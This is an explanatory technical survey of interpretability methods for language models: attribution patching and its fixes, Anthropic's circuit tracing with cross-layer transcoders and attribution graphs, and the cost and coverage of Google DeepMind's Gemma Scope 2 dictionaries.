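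An important component can also score near zero when its effects cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the logit difference by 2.0 directly but lowers it by 1.8 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 11%, the two effects cancel and the neuron scores about zero. To fix this, Kramár and colleagues propose GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then adds up the absolute scores and divides by one less than the number of layers. In a 12-layer model, blocking the later layer would leave the direct effect of 2.0, and the other passes would still score about zero, so the neuron's final score would be about 2.0 ÷ 11 = 0.18.

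GradDrop greatly improved the rank of three neurons in Pythia-12B that ordinary attribution patching had badly underrated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects were cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so its low score must have had another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes.

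### Gains from AtP\*

AtP\* combines the attention fix with GradDrop. On GPT-2 small it would need fewer than 30 forward passes for each prompt pair, compared with about four for ordinary attribution patching. Kramár and colleagues tested both methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to find the most important components, including the passes used to check them, and plotted these counts as curves instead of reporting a single speed-up. Ordinary attribution patching needed fewer passes than random-order testing, random groups and the other alternatives, and AtP\* needed fewer still.

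How much the fixes help depends on the components and the prompts. The attention fix recovered most of the missed components in a test on attention heads. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another. For neurons on a large set of prompts, they recommend ordinary attribution patching.

Kramár and colleagues used prompt pairs that differ in one fact, such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:". The methods worked almost as well on two unrelated passages, so they do not seem to need closely matched prompts. But on the name-prediction task, AtP\* was noticeably less accurate when the researchers patched activations from the correct prompt into the altered one instead of the reverse, and they could not explain why.

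### Large patches and LayerNorm

Attribution patching also drops the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which measures curvature. Doubling the size of a patch doubles the first-order term but quadruples the second-order one, so the estimate tends to be worse for large patches. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for attention heads and most layer outputs, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. He suggests that they fail for the first MLP layer because it works like an extension of the embedding. There is no meaningful token halfway between "Mary" and "John", so a linear estimate of the effect of swapping them is unlikely to be accurate.

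Nanda also blamed LayerNorm for much of the error in the residual stream, and suggested treating its divisor as a constant in the backward pass. Kramár and colleagues analysed this idea with a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. If the original vector is (1, 0), two patches give these results:

| Patched vector | True output | Ordinary estimate | Estimate with a constant divisor |
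|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1.3, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.3, 0) |

A constant divisor helps when a patch changes the vector's direction a lot but its length only a little, as patching the whole residual stream might do. It hurts when a patch mainly changes the length, so it would hide entropy neurons. Kramár and colleagues expect it to be generally unhelpful for single heads and neurons, but they did not test this on a real model.

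If LayerNorm were the main source of error, attribution patching should improve in a model without it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 name-prediction prompts, using their GPT-2 small without LayerNorm and the control that kept it. They patched the residual stream before every block, where they expected LayerNorm to cause the largest errors. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors across all token positions and subtracted the sum for the model without LayerNorm from the control's.

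A positive difference would mean that removing LayerNorm had helped. The average over the layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the model without LayerNorm was very slightly worse on average, by an amount that was small compared with the variation between layers.

Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinear steps, which would include attention and the MLP layers. Their result is good evidence that LayerNorm isn't the main cause in GPT-2 small, at least on this task. LayerNorm might still cause some error in the original model. Removing it makes the inputs to attention and MLP layers vary more in size, which could create new errors that offset the gain.

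The test did not cover heads or neurons, but removing LayerNorm would probably help even less for them. Nanda points out that a small patch is usually almost at right angles to the residual stream vector, so it hardly changes the vector's length.

### What a low score supports

A low score can come from the choice of prompts. Suppose a researcher pairs "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with a version in which Mary gives the drink. The two prompts are identical through the comma, and GPT-2's activations at each position depend only on that token and earlier ones. So $a_2 - a_1 = 0$ for every component at the first 10 of the 15 positions, and the score is exactly zero. This includes 368,640 of the 552,960 neuron positions and the Previous Token heads at "went", which are part of Wang and colleagues' circuit. A pair of prompts that changed the first "John" could give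 those heads a high score.

Components that compute the same thing on both prompts also score near zero, even if they are essential to the answer. This includes any that make GPT-2 small predict a name rather than another kind of word.

Even an accurate estimate can be low for a component that matters. For example, patching a head may have little effect if a backup head compensates for it. A component that responds to only one name may also have a large effect on a few prompts but almost none on average. Kramár and colleagues saw this in a few cases.

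Researchers can also limit the risk of missing an important component. After setting aside the top 1,024 components, for example, they patch random sets of the rest and compare the results from sets that include each component with those from sets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the effect that any of the remaining components is likely to have. This limit assumes that the effects of different components roughly add up, and it applies only to the prompts and metric tested.

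Such a limit lets researchers say that no component outside the shortlist is likely to have an effect above a certain size when they patch it alone on those prompts. A low score without a limit is only a reason to study other components first.

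## Anthropic's circuit tracing: MLP layers replaced, attention and normalisation held fixed

Attribution patching can produce a shortlist of neurons, but researchers still have to work out what each one does, and superposition makes this difficult. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that first replaces the neurons with units that are easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and tests it mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model from October 2024.

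Anthropic's method explains the computation in the MLP layers and takes each head's attention pattern as given. This is nearly the reverse of the study by Wang and colleagues, which explained how 26 attention heads choose a name and left every MLP layer running without explaining what it computes. On that study's name-prediction task, Anthropic's method could trace "Mary" from its place in the sentence to the output through the Name Mover heads, but it could not show how the S-Inhibition heads steer the Name Movers away from "John", because they do so by changing where the Name Movers attend.

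### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE trained on an MLP layer's output can describe that output, but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder is a similar sparse dictionary, but it learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. Each feature has encoder weights, which determine what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation.

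In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(x^\ell W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} a^{\ell'} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$$

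JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the real MLP output, and a penalty on active features keeps most features at zero.

| Model | Features in the largest transcoder | Average active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
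| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Cross-layer transcoder features write to several layers, which makes the resulting explanations shorter. The norm of the residual stream often grows from layer to layer, so a signal of constant size becomes smaller after normalisation. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep amplifying information to preserve it. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in layer 1.

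This simplification can also hide part of the original model's computation. The separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version did not. If the original model also does this, the cross-layer version's shorter explanation of how the model reaches "Denmark" is wrong.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features, input tokens and logits affect one another on a single prompt. The researchers build it in six steps:

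1. Run the prompt through the original model and record every attention pattern, normalisation divisor and MLP output.
2. Replace each MLP layer's output with the sum of what the transcoder's features write to that layer.
3. Add an error node at each layer and token position, equal to the real MLP output minus this sum.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their recorded values.
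5. Work backwards from the logits of the likely next tokens, and calculate how much each node adds to each later node.
6. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on those logits.

The first four steps produce what Ameisen and colleagues call a local replacement model. Its output on that prompt is identical to the original model's. This is not evidence that the features are good, because the error nodes contain whatever the transcoders fail to capture, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Even a transcoder with no active features would produce identical output, since the error nodes would then contain every MLP output.

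A harder test leaves out the error nodes and lets attention and normalisation run as usual. In this test, the replacement for the 18-layer model gave the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy tokens and tokens the model got wrong, so 50% is not the rate for ordinary text.

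### Why freezing makes each effect a product

The transcoder represents the nonlinear computation inside each MLP layer as separate nodes, so the connections between features don't pass through it. Attention and normalisation are the only nonlinear steps left between features, and freezing them makes both linear.

Suppose feature $s$ is active at an early token and feature $t$ at the last one. Feature $s$ has an activation of 2 and a decoder vector of (1, 2). One attention head copies this vector unchanged to the last position with a weight of 0.5, the normalisation steps on the way divide it by 2 in total, and $t$ has encoder weights (3, 1). The connection from $s$ to $t$ then has a fixed weight

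$$w_{s \to t} = \frac{0.5 \times (1 \times 3 + 2 \times 1)}{2} = 1.25$$

and the effect of $s$ on the input of $t$ is its activation times this weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t} = 2 \times 1.25 = 2.5$$

Doubling the activation of $s$ doubles its effect only if the attention weight and the divisor stay the same. In the last row below, the larger activation also increases the attention weight and the length of the residual stream vector.

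| | Activation of $s$ | Attention weight | Divisor | Effect on $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Doubled, frozen | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Doubled, not frozen | 4 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 6.4 |

In a real graph, $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum of every route from $s$ to $t$ through attention heads and the residual stream. If $s$ also activates a third feature that affects $t$, that route appears as a separate path. The effects of all nodes on $t$ add up exactly to its input before JumpReLU. If $s$ contributes 2.5 in the original run and the other nodes contribute 1.0, the input to $t$ is 3.5. With a threshold of 1.5, $t$ is active, but removing $s$ would lower its input to 1.0 and switch it off. So the input to each feature is linear in the graph, but the feature's output can still jump when that input crosses the threshold.

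Freezing normalisation has the same drawback here as in direct logit attribution: the divisor would change if a researcher actually removed a node.

### Two-step reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found two routes to this answer in the attribution graph. In one, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". In the other, Dallas features promote "Austin" directly, through a memorised link between the two cities.

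They then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that an intermediate representation of the state influences the answer. Arora and colleagues later found a similar Texas step among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, so the step isn't specific to one model or to transcoders.

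The method can also separate computations that happen in parallel. When Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of paths tracked the approximate size of the sum and another tracked its last digit, as in Zhou and colleagues' study of GPT-2 XL. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, getting only the last digit wrong.

More unexpectedly, when Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features changed the second line's final word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not have planned the other half, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the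 planned words.

### The parts that features do not explain

An error node has no inputs, so a researcher can't trace an explanation back past it. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much error nodes leave unexplained. Completeness is the share of input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the logits that can be traced back to the input tokens.

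On one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 but the replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because contributions from error nodes accumulate along a path. If error nodes supply 20% of the input at each of two steps, only 64% traces back to tokens. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness on this prompt was almost as high, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

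Unusual text can make the error nodes dominate. When a request for password-stealing software was written with scrambled capitals and spelling, Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what had activated the refusal features.

The size of the graphs also limits what researchers can analyse, since even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers then group related features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked for all their cases. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this work.

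Lindsey and colleagues say that graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the method worked, they usually understood the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests. The published cases are successes, so they show what the method can find but give little evidence of how often it would work on a new prompt.

### Prompts where attention does the important work

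Because attention patterns are frozen, circuit tracing shows what information moved between positions, but not why a head attended where it did. This omission matters little if the interesting computation is in the MLP layers, but on some prompts it excludes nearly everything a researcher would want to know.

In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show how the model found it. Induction heads probably do this. Elhage and colleagues could already explain these heads in 2021, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method could be seen as a regression in this respect.

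Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku chose B. The graph showed that the model had copied "B" from the list of options, but not how it had selected 1945. The researchers later found features for a correct answer, and interventions showed that these features mattered, but they could only guess how the features directed attention to the right option.

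### Tracing attention scores to pairs of features

In July 2025, Anthropic researchers added a way to explain attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that a head computes before the softmax. It depends on two vectors, one at the position that attends and one at the position it might attend to. If SAE features rewrite the first vector as $\sum_i a_i f_i$ and the second as $\sum_j b_j g_j$, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

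$$\mathrm{score} \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\big(f_i\,W_Q W_K^\top\,g_j^\top\big)$$

A head's attention score also includes terms for biases and for what the SAEs fail to reconstruct. With 100 active features at each position, the score has 10,000 feature-pair terms, so researchers list and interpret the largest.

Researchers also need to know which heads to examine. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through any head or stay in the residual stream, which gives 13 options at each layer and 371,293 routes across five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid these multi-layer routes by placing SAE features at every layer of the residual stream, so that each connection crosses only one layer and they can calculate each head's share of it.

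For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they found heads whose scores depended on a general preference for names and on a match between features for the names of aunts and uncles at both positions. When they removed these features from the heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted other typical names for an aunt. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

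The method also gave explanations for other prompts:

- **Multiple choice.** The heads favour positions with "correct answer" features. Suppressing these features at B and adding them at A or C changed the model's answer. Error nodes still hid much of how the model recognised 1945 as correct.
- **Opposites.** Asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku uses heads that respond to "opposite" features. Suppressing those features made it predict synonyms of "petit".
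- **True or false.** Asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku uses one set of heads that attend when a property fits and another that attend when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

The last result surprised the researchers, who had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question. They found no clear evidence that it did. The same heads also seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

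In the extension, effects that pass through the MLP layers are no longer linear, because SAE features don't replace those layers as transcoders do. The calculated effects may therefore hold only very close to the original run, and may be harder to interpret. Kamath and colleagues had tried two alternatives that avoid this, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. The method also explains each attention score separately, although the softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of the others. Researchers still have to compare scores by hand to find out why a head ignored a position.

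Other groups are working on the same gap. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into contributions from features and measures how much remains unexplained. A team at Fudan University has added interpretable attention units to the MLP transcoders. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

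### Use by other researchers

Anthropic also released open-source tools, built by two of its research fellows, for making attribution graphs. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the library in *Circuit-Tracer*. Their co-authors include two of the original method's developers, so the paper is not an independent check of the method. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents another library for training cross-layer transcoders and computing attribution graphs.

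Researchers have since applied similar methods to models that process or generate images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a separate transcoder for each layer of Gemma-3-4b-it, which processes images and text, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuits. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 targeted MLP layers in an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], with transcoders and leaves attention and normalisation running. On 512 prompts, with no error terms to correct the output, the altered model produced much the same images as the original. This supports using the transcoders as substitutes for the MLP layers, but similar images don't prove that the two models compute them in the same way.

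Arora and colleagues found small circuits of neurons, which challenges the need for transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoder features did much better than neurons on their measures, which included automated ratings of interpretability, but that study selected neurons by how active they were, not by their estimated effect on the output. The two studies used different models and measures, so they don't settle which units are better.

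### Features that are just below the cutoff

An attribution graph normally includes only features that are active on the prompt, but an inactive feature can still matter if something has suppressed it. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and the name of a well-known person suppresses them. The graph therefore leaves out features that a researcher needs to explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing his name with an invented one, "Michael Batkin".

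Features that are almost active cause a related problem. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features at each position and set the rest to zero. Suppose an SAE keeps two features, and an intervention at an earlier layer lowers the second one's score slightly:

| | Score before | Score after | Activation before | Activation after |
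|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Feature 2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 |

A standard graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts that feature 2 will fall by 0.2 and nothing else will change. In fact, feature 2 disappears and feature 3 replaces it.

Li found that such swaps are common. Across five pairs of public SAEs for small Pythia models, removing one feature changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. On one pair, the standard graph's predictions of the new activations had a median error of 0.739, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. When Li added the predicted changes to every feature's score and selected the top features again, the error fell to 0.121.

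But the corrected method predicted the model's output less accurately, even though it predicted activations better. Its average error on 4,893 interventions in a subject-verb agreement task was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. Swapping features 2 and 3 changes the SAE's description a lot even when the model's activation barely changes. The SAE's reconstruction error also changes and cancels most of the difference, but the test held that error fixed.

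Error nodes in an attribution graph are held fixed in the same way, so Li's results are a reason for caution about a graph's predictions for interventions. They may not apply in full to Anthropic's graphs, because Li did not test cross-layer transcoders. Anthropic's transcoders use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold, so one feature becoming active doesn't force another to switch off. However, a feature's activation still jumps from zero when it crosses the threshold. The standard graph's error was only 0.075 on a pair of SAEs whose activations rise smoothly from zero.

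The selection also depends on the random starting point of training. Li trained several SAEs on the same model from different starting points. Features from one SAE could reconstruct 85% of another's graph, by a measure based on squared connection strengths, but only 47% when Li kept just the features active in each. Most of the drop came from features just below the cutoff. Two researchers could therefore get noticeably different graphs for the same prompt, even if their SAEs contain much the same information.

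### Checking a graph in the original model

An attribution graph accounts for one output on one prompt, with attention patterns held fixed at their values in the original model. It describes the local replacement model, which could reach the same output as the original model by a different mechanism. Researchers therefore have to change features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph.

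Ameisen and colleagues did this on 20 prompts, ablating each feature in turn. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Part of this agreement is automatic, because if feature A writes directly to feature B and attention is frozen, suppressing A must change B roughly as the graph predicts. The experiment is more informative when it tests whether the change in B then affects feature C and the model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the answer the most important evidence.

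Ameisen and colleagues got less favourable results from a broader comparison, in which they made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The effects differed most in size, which the researchers suspect is because the normalisation divisors were frozen.

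Anthropic's tests on individual prompts were also quite lenient. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to push features to negative values instead of setting them to zero. They also froze attention patterns in the original model, so the tests would miss any effect that works by changing where heads attend. Repeating an intervention without freezing attention would show whether the predicted effect still occurs.

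For the Dallas prompt, the graph alone supports the claim that Texas features contribute to "Austin" in the local replacement model. The switch to "Sacramento" supports the same claim about Haiku itself. Showing that Haiku generally finds capitals this way would require tests on other cities and other wordings of the question.

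## Gemma Scope 2: dividing a training budget among layers and sites

To follow features through a model, researchers need a sparse dictionary, such as an SAE or transcoder, at every layer. Training these takes so much computation and storage that few groups can cover a large model. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a free set of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 language models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The set covers every layer of all five model sizes, but four layers of each model have many more dictionaries than the rest.

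### Sites and layers in the release

In the release's technical report, a layer means a whole block, with both its attention layer and its MLP layer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe SAEs at three sites in each layer:

- the attention output, which joins the outputs of all the heads before the matrix $W_O$ maps them into the residual stream;
- the MLP output, after a normalisation step that Gemma applies to it;
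- the residual stream at the end of the layer.

They also trained transcoders for the MLP layers. Some of these have a skip connection, a matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ that adds a linear function of the input directly to the predicted output:

$$\hat{y} = f(x)\,W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}} + x\,W_{\text{skip}}$$

In a transcoder with a skip connection, the features $f(x)$ only have to represent the nonlinear part of what the MLP layer does. These transcoders reconstructed the layer's output better than transcoders without skip connections that had the same number of active features.

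The table shows the dictionaries trained for each model. Width is the number of features in a dictionary, and the last figures in each cell are the target numbers of active features per token.

| Dictionary | Every layer | Layers at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% depth |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs at three sites | Widths 16K and 262K; 10 or 100 active | Widths 16K, 65K and 262K, plus 1M for the residual stream; 10, 50 or 150 active |
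| Transcoders, with and without skip connections | Widths 16K and 262K; 10 or 100 active | Widths 16K, 65K and 262K; 10, 50 or 150 active |
| Crosscoders | None | Widths 65K, 262K, 524K and 1M; 50 or 150 active |
| Cross-layer transcoders | 270M and 1B models only: widths 262K and 524K; 50 or 150 active | No separate set |

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on several layers at once. In Gemma Scope 2, each crosscoder feature reads one of the four chosen layers and helps to reconstruct that layer and the later ones among the four. A crosscoder can therefore use a single feature to represent something that persists through the model, while separate SAEs would each have to learn it.

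The technical report lists no dictionary for the token embedding or for MLP neuron activations, and gives no reason for either omission. MLP neurons may have been left out because their SAEs would be larger. In Gemma 3 27B, an MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so an SAE trained on the neurons would need about four times as many parameters as a residual stream SAE of the same width. A large dictionary for the embedding might reveal little, because Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens and a 262K-wide SAE could give each token its own feature.

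The first residual-stream SAE reads the output of the first block, so a researcher using these SAEs to study how Gemma represents numbers would see token embeddings only after the first block has modified them. The release also has no dictionary for attention patterns or normalisation divisors.

### The cost of a single-layer dictionary

An SAE's encoder and decoder matrices each have one entry for every pair of a feature and an activation dimension. With $M$ features and $n$ dimensions,

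$$\text{parameters} \approx 2Mn$$

The biases and thresholds add very little. Taking 5,376 as the number of dimensions in Gemma 3 27B's residual stream, one SAE has the following size:

| Width | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 176 million |
| 65,536 | 705 million |
| 262,144 | 2.82 billion |
| 1,048,576 | 11.3 billion |

The 262K SAE has about a tenth as many parameters as the language model, yet it covers only one site in one layer at one level of sparsity. Because of the extra widths, the four chosen layers account for more than a third of all residual-stream SAE parameters for the 27B base model, which has 62 layers.

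Training one dictionary is manageable for a well-equipped team. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of the project, for the earlier Gemma 2 models. A 131K-wide SAE took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, processing the 8 billion tokens used for most SAEs would take about a day. But the team released more than 2,000 SAEs, counting versions with different levels of sparsity.

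A wider dictionary reconstructs activations more accurately for the same number of active features, but it doesn't always find more concepts. Some features of a narrow SAE split into several specialised ones in a wider SAE. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the penalty on active features may encourage this, because using one feature for a common combination of concepts incurs a smaller penalty than using two separate features.

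### The cost of a cross-layer transcoder

Because a cross-layer transcoder's features also write to later layers, the number of decoder blocks grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. In a model with $L$ layers, features in the first layer need $L$ decoder blocks, those in the second need $L-1$, and so on. The total is

$$L + (L-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

This comes to 351 blocks for the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B and 1,953 for the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. There are also $L$ encoder blocks. Separate transcoders with the same number of features per layer would need only $2L$ blocks in all, so the cross-layer version is larger by a factor of

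$$\frac{L + L(L+1)/2}{2L} = \frac{L+3}{4}$$

A full cross-layer transcoder has 7.25 times as many parameters as a set of single-layer transcoders with the same number of features per layer for the 1B model, and 16.25 times as many for the 27B model. With 16,384 features per layer, a full cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 3 27B would have about 177 billion parameters, more than six times as many as the model. This is probably why DeepMind trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. A crosscoder on four layers needs 10 decoder blocks however deep the model is, and DeepMind trained one for every model size.

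*Sparse kernels* reduce the computation but not the number of parameters. Suppose a cross-layer transcoder for the 1B model has 16,384 features per layer, or 425,984 in total, and 150 are active on a token. Ordinary matrix multiplication would process the decoder vectors of all the features, multiplying nearly all of them by zero. A sparse kernel looks up only the vectors of the 150 active features. The encoder still has to score every feature to find the active ones, but that work grows only in proportion to the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues estimate that the total computation then also grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They spread the decoder weights over many chips because the parameters still take up as much memory.

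The technical report is inconsistent about how widely the team used sparse kernels. The introduction describes them as part of the training setup. According to an appendix, they did not help with JumpReLU SAEs, the only kind in the release, but the team usually trained multi-layer dictionaries with BatchTopK and converted them to JumpReLU afterwards. BatchTopK fixes the total number of active features in each batch, which suits sparse kernels. Most likely, the team used the kernels for multi-layer dictionaries but not for single-layer ones.

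The team also saved training time by building multi-layer dictionaries from finished single-layer ones:

1. Start with the earliest layer and take features from the beginning of its dictionary. The single-layer training method, called Matryoshka training, tends to put the most broadly useful features first.
2. For each of these features, exclude the most similar ones in later layers. The similarity measure is the dot product between the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector.
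3. Take features from the next layer, skipping any excluded ones, and continue through the remaining layers.
4. Train the combined dictionary, lowering the target number of active features over 50,000 steps.

When the team simply joined dictionaries, they got several copies of the same concept from different layers. The exclusions leave room for more distinct features.

In one crosscoder, the decoder vectors were still fairly similar to their starting values at the end of training. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer features are good approximations of what a multi-layer model has to learn. But training may also tend to keep the vectors near their starting values, wherever those are. Comparing the result with a crosscoder trained from random weights would help distinguish these explanations.

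### Total computation and storage

Lieberum and colleagues report that the first Gemma Scope used more than 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the blog post announcing that release, gives the figure as about 15% of the training computation of Gemma 2 9B. Both come to roughly 6 or 7 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token.

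The first project also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than running the language model again. Generating activations during training makes more sense for a team that lacks disk space or knows in advance exactly which dictionaries it wants.

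For the second release, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement of 19 December, gives approximately 110 petabytes of stored data, about five times as much as before. The technical report doesn't include this number, but a rough calculation supports it. Suppose the team again stored 8 billion tokens with four bytes per number. The residual stream of the 27B model would then need

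$$5{,}376 \times 4 \times 62 \times 8 \times 10^9 \approx 1.07 \times 10^{16}\ \text{bytes},$$

or 10.7 petabytes. The other two sites and the transcoders' inputs would bring this to around 40 petabytes for one of the five models, so 110 petabytes for the whole project is plausible.

The announcement also says that the team trained over 1 trillion parameters, which seems to be a loose lower bound. For the 27B base model, the residual-stream and MLP-output SAEs that cover every layer have about 743 billion parameters in total, and the transcoders have about the same number. These alone come to roughly 1.5 trillion.

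Storage also affects how to divide the budget. In the first project, several training jobs could read the same stored activations at once. Once a team has stored a layer's activations, trying another width there requires only more training, while covering a new layer also requires more storage. This favours testing many settings at a few layers, although McDougall and colleagues don't give it as their reason.

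### Coverage in other projects

In two prominent 2024 studies, Anthropic and OpenAI each trained SAEs on the residual stream at a single layer of a large model. Anthropic chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because it expected to find abstract features there. It also noted that SAEs take less compute to train on the residual stream than on the wider MLP activations. OpenAI chose a layer about five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, expecting it to contain many features without being too specialised for predicting the next token.

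More recent releases have tried to cover whole models, including two suites for Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, but only at the residual stream. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers more sites in fewer and smaller models.

| Suite | Models | Sites | Layers |
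|---|---|---|---|
| First Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Three | All |
| | Gemma 2 27B | Residual stream | 3 of 46 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Three, plus transcoders | All |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven models, 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream | All |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B and 4B | Three | All |
| | Qwen3-8B | Residual stream | First 9 of 36 |

Neither Qwen suite includes transcoders, so neither is enough to trace circuits through MLP layers as Anthropic did. He and colleagues studied the chat versions of the models, whereas *Qwen-Scope* mostly uses the base versions. For Qwen3-8B, He and colleagues have finished nine layers, all in the first quarter of the model and far from where Anthropic and OpenAI looked, and they plan to train the rest.

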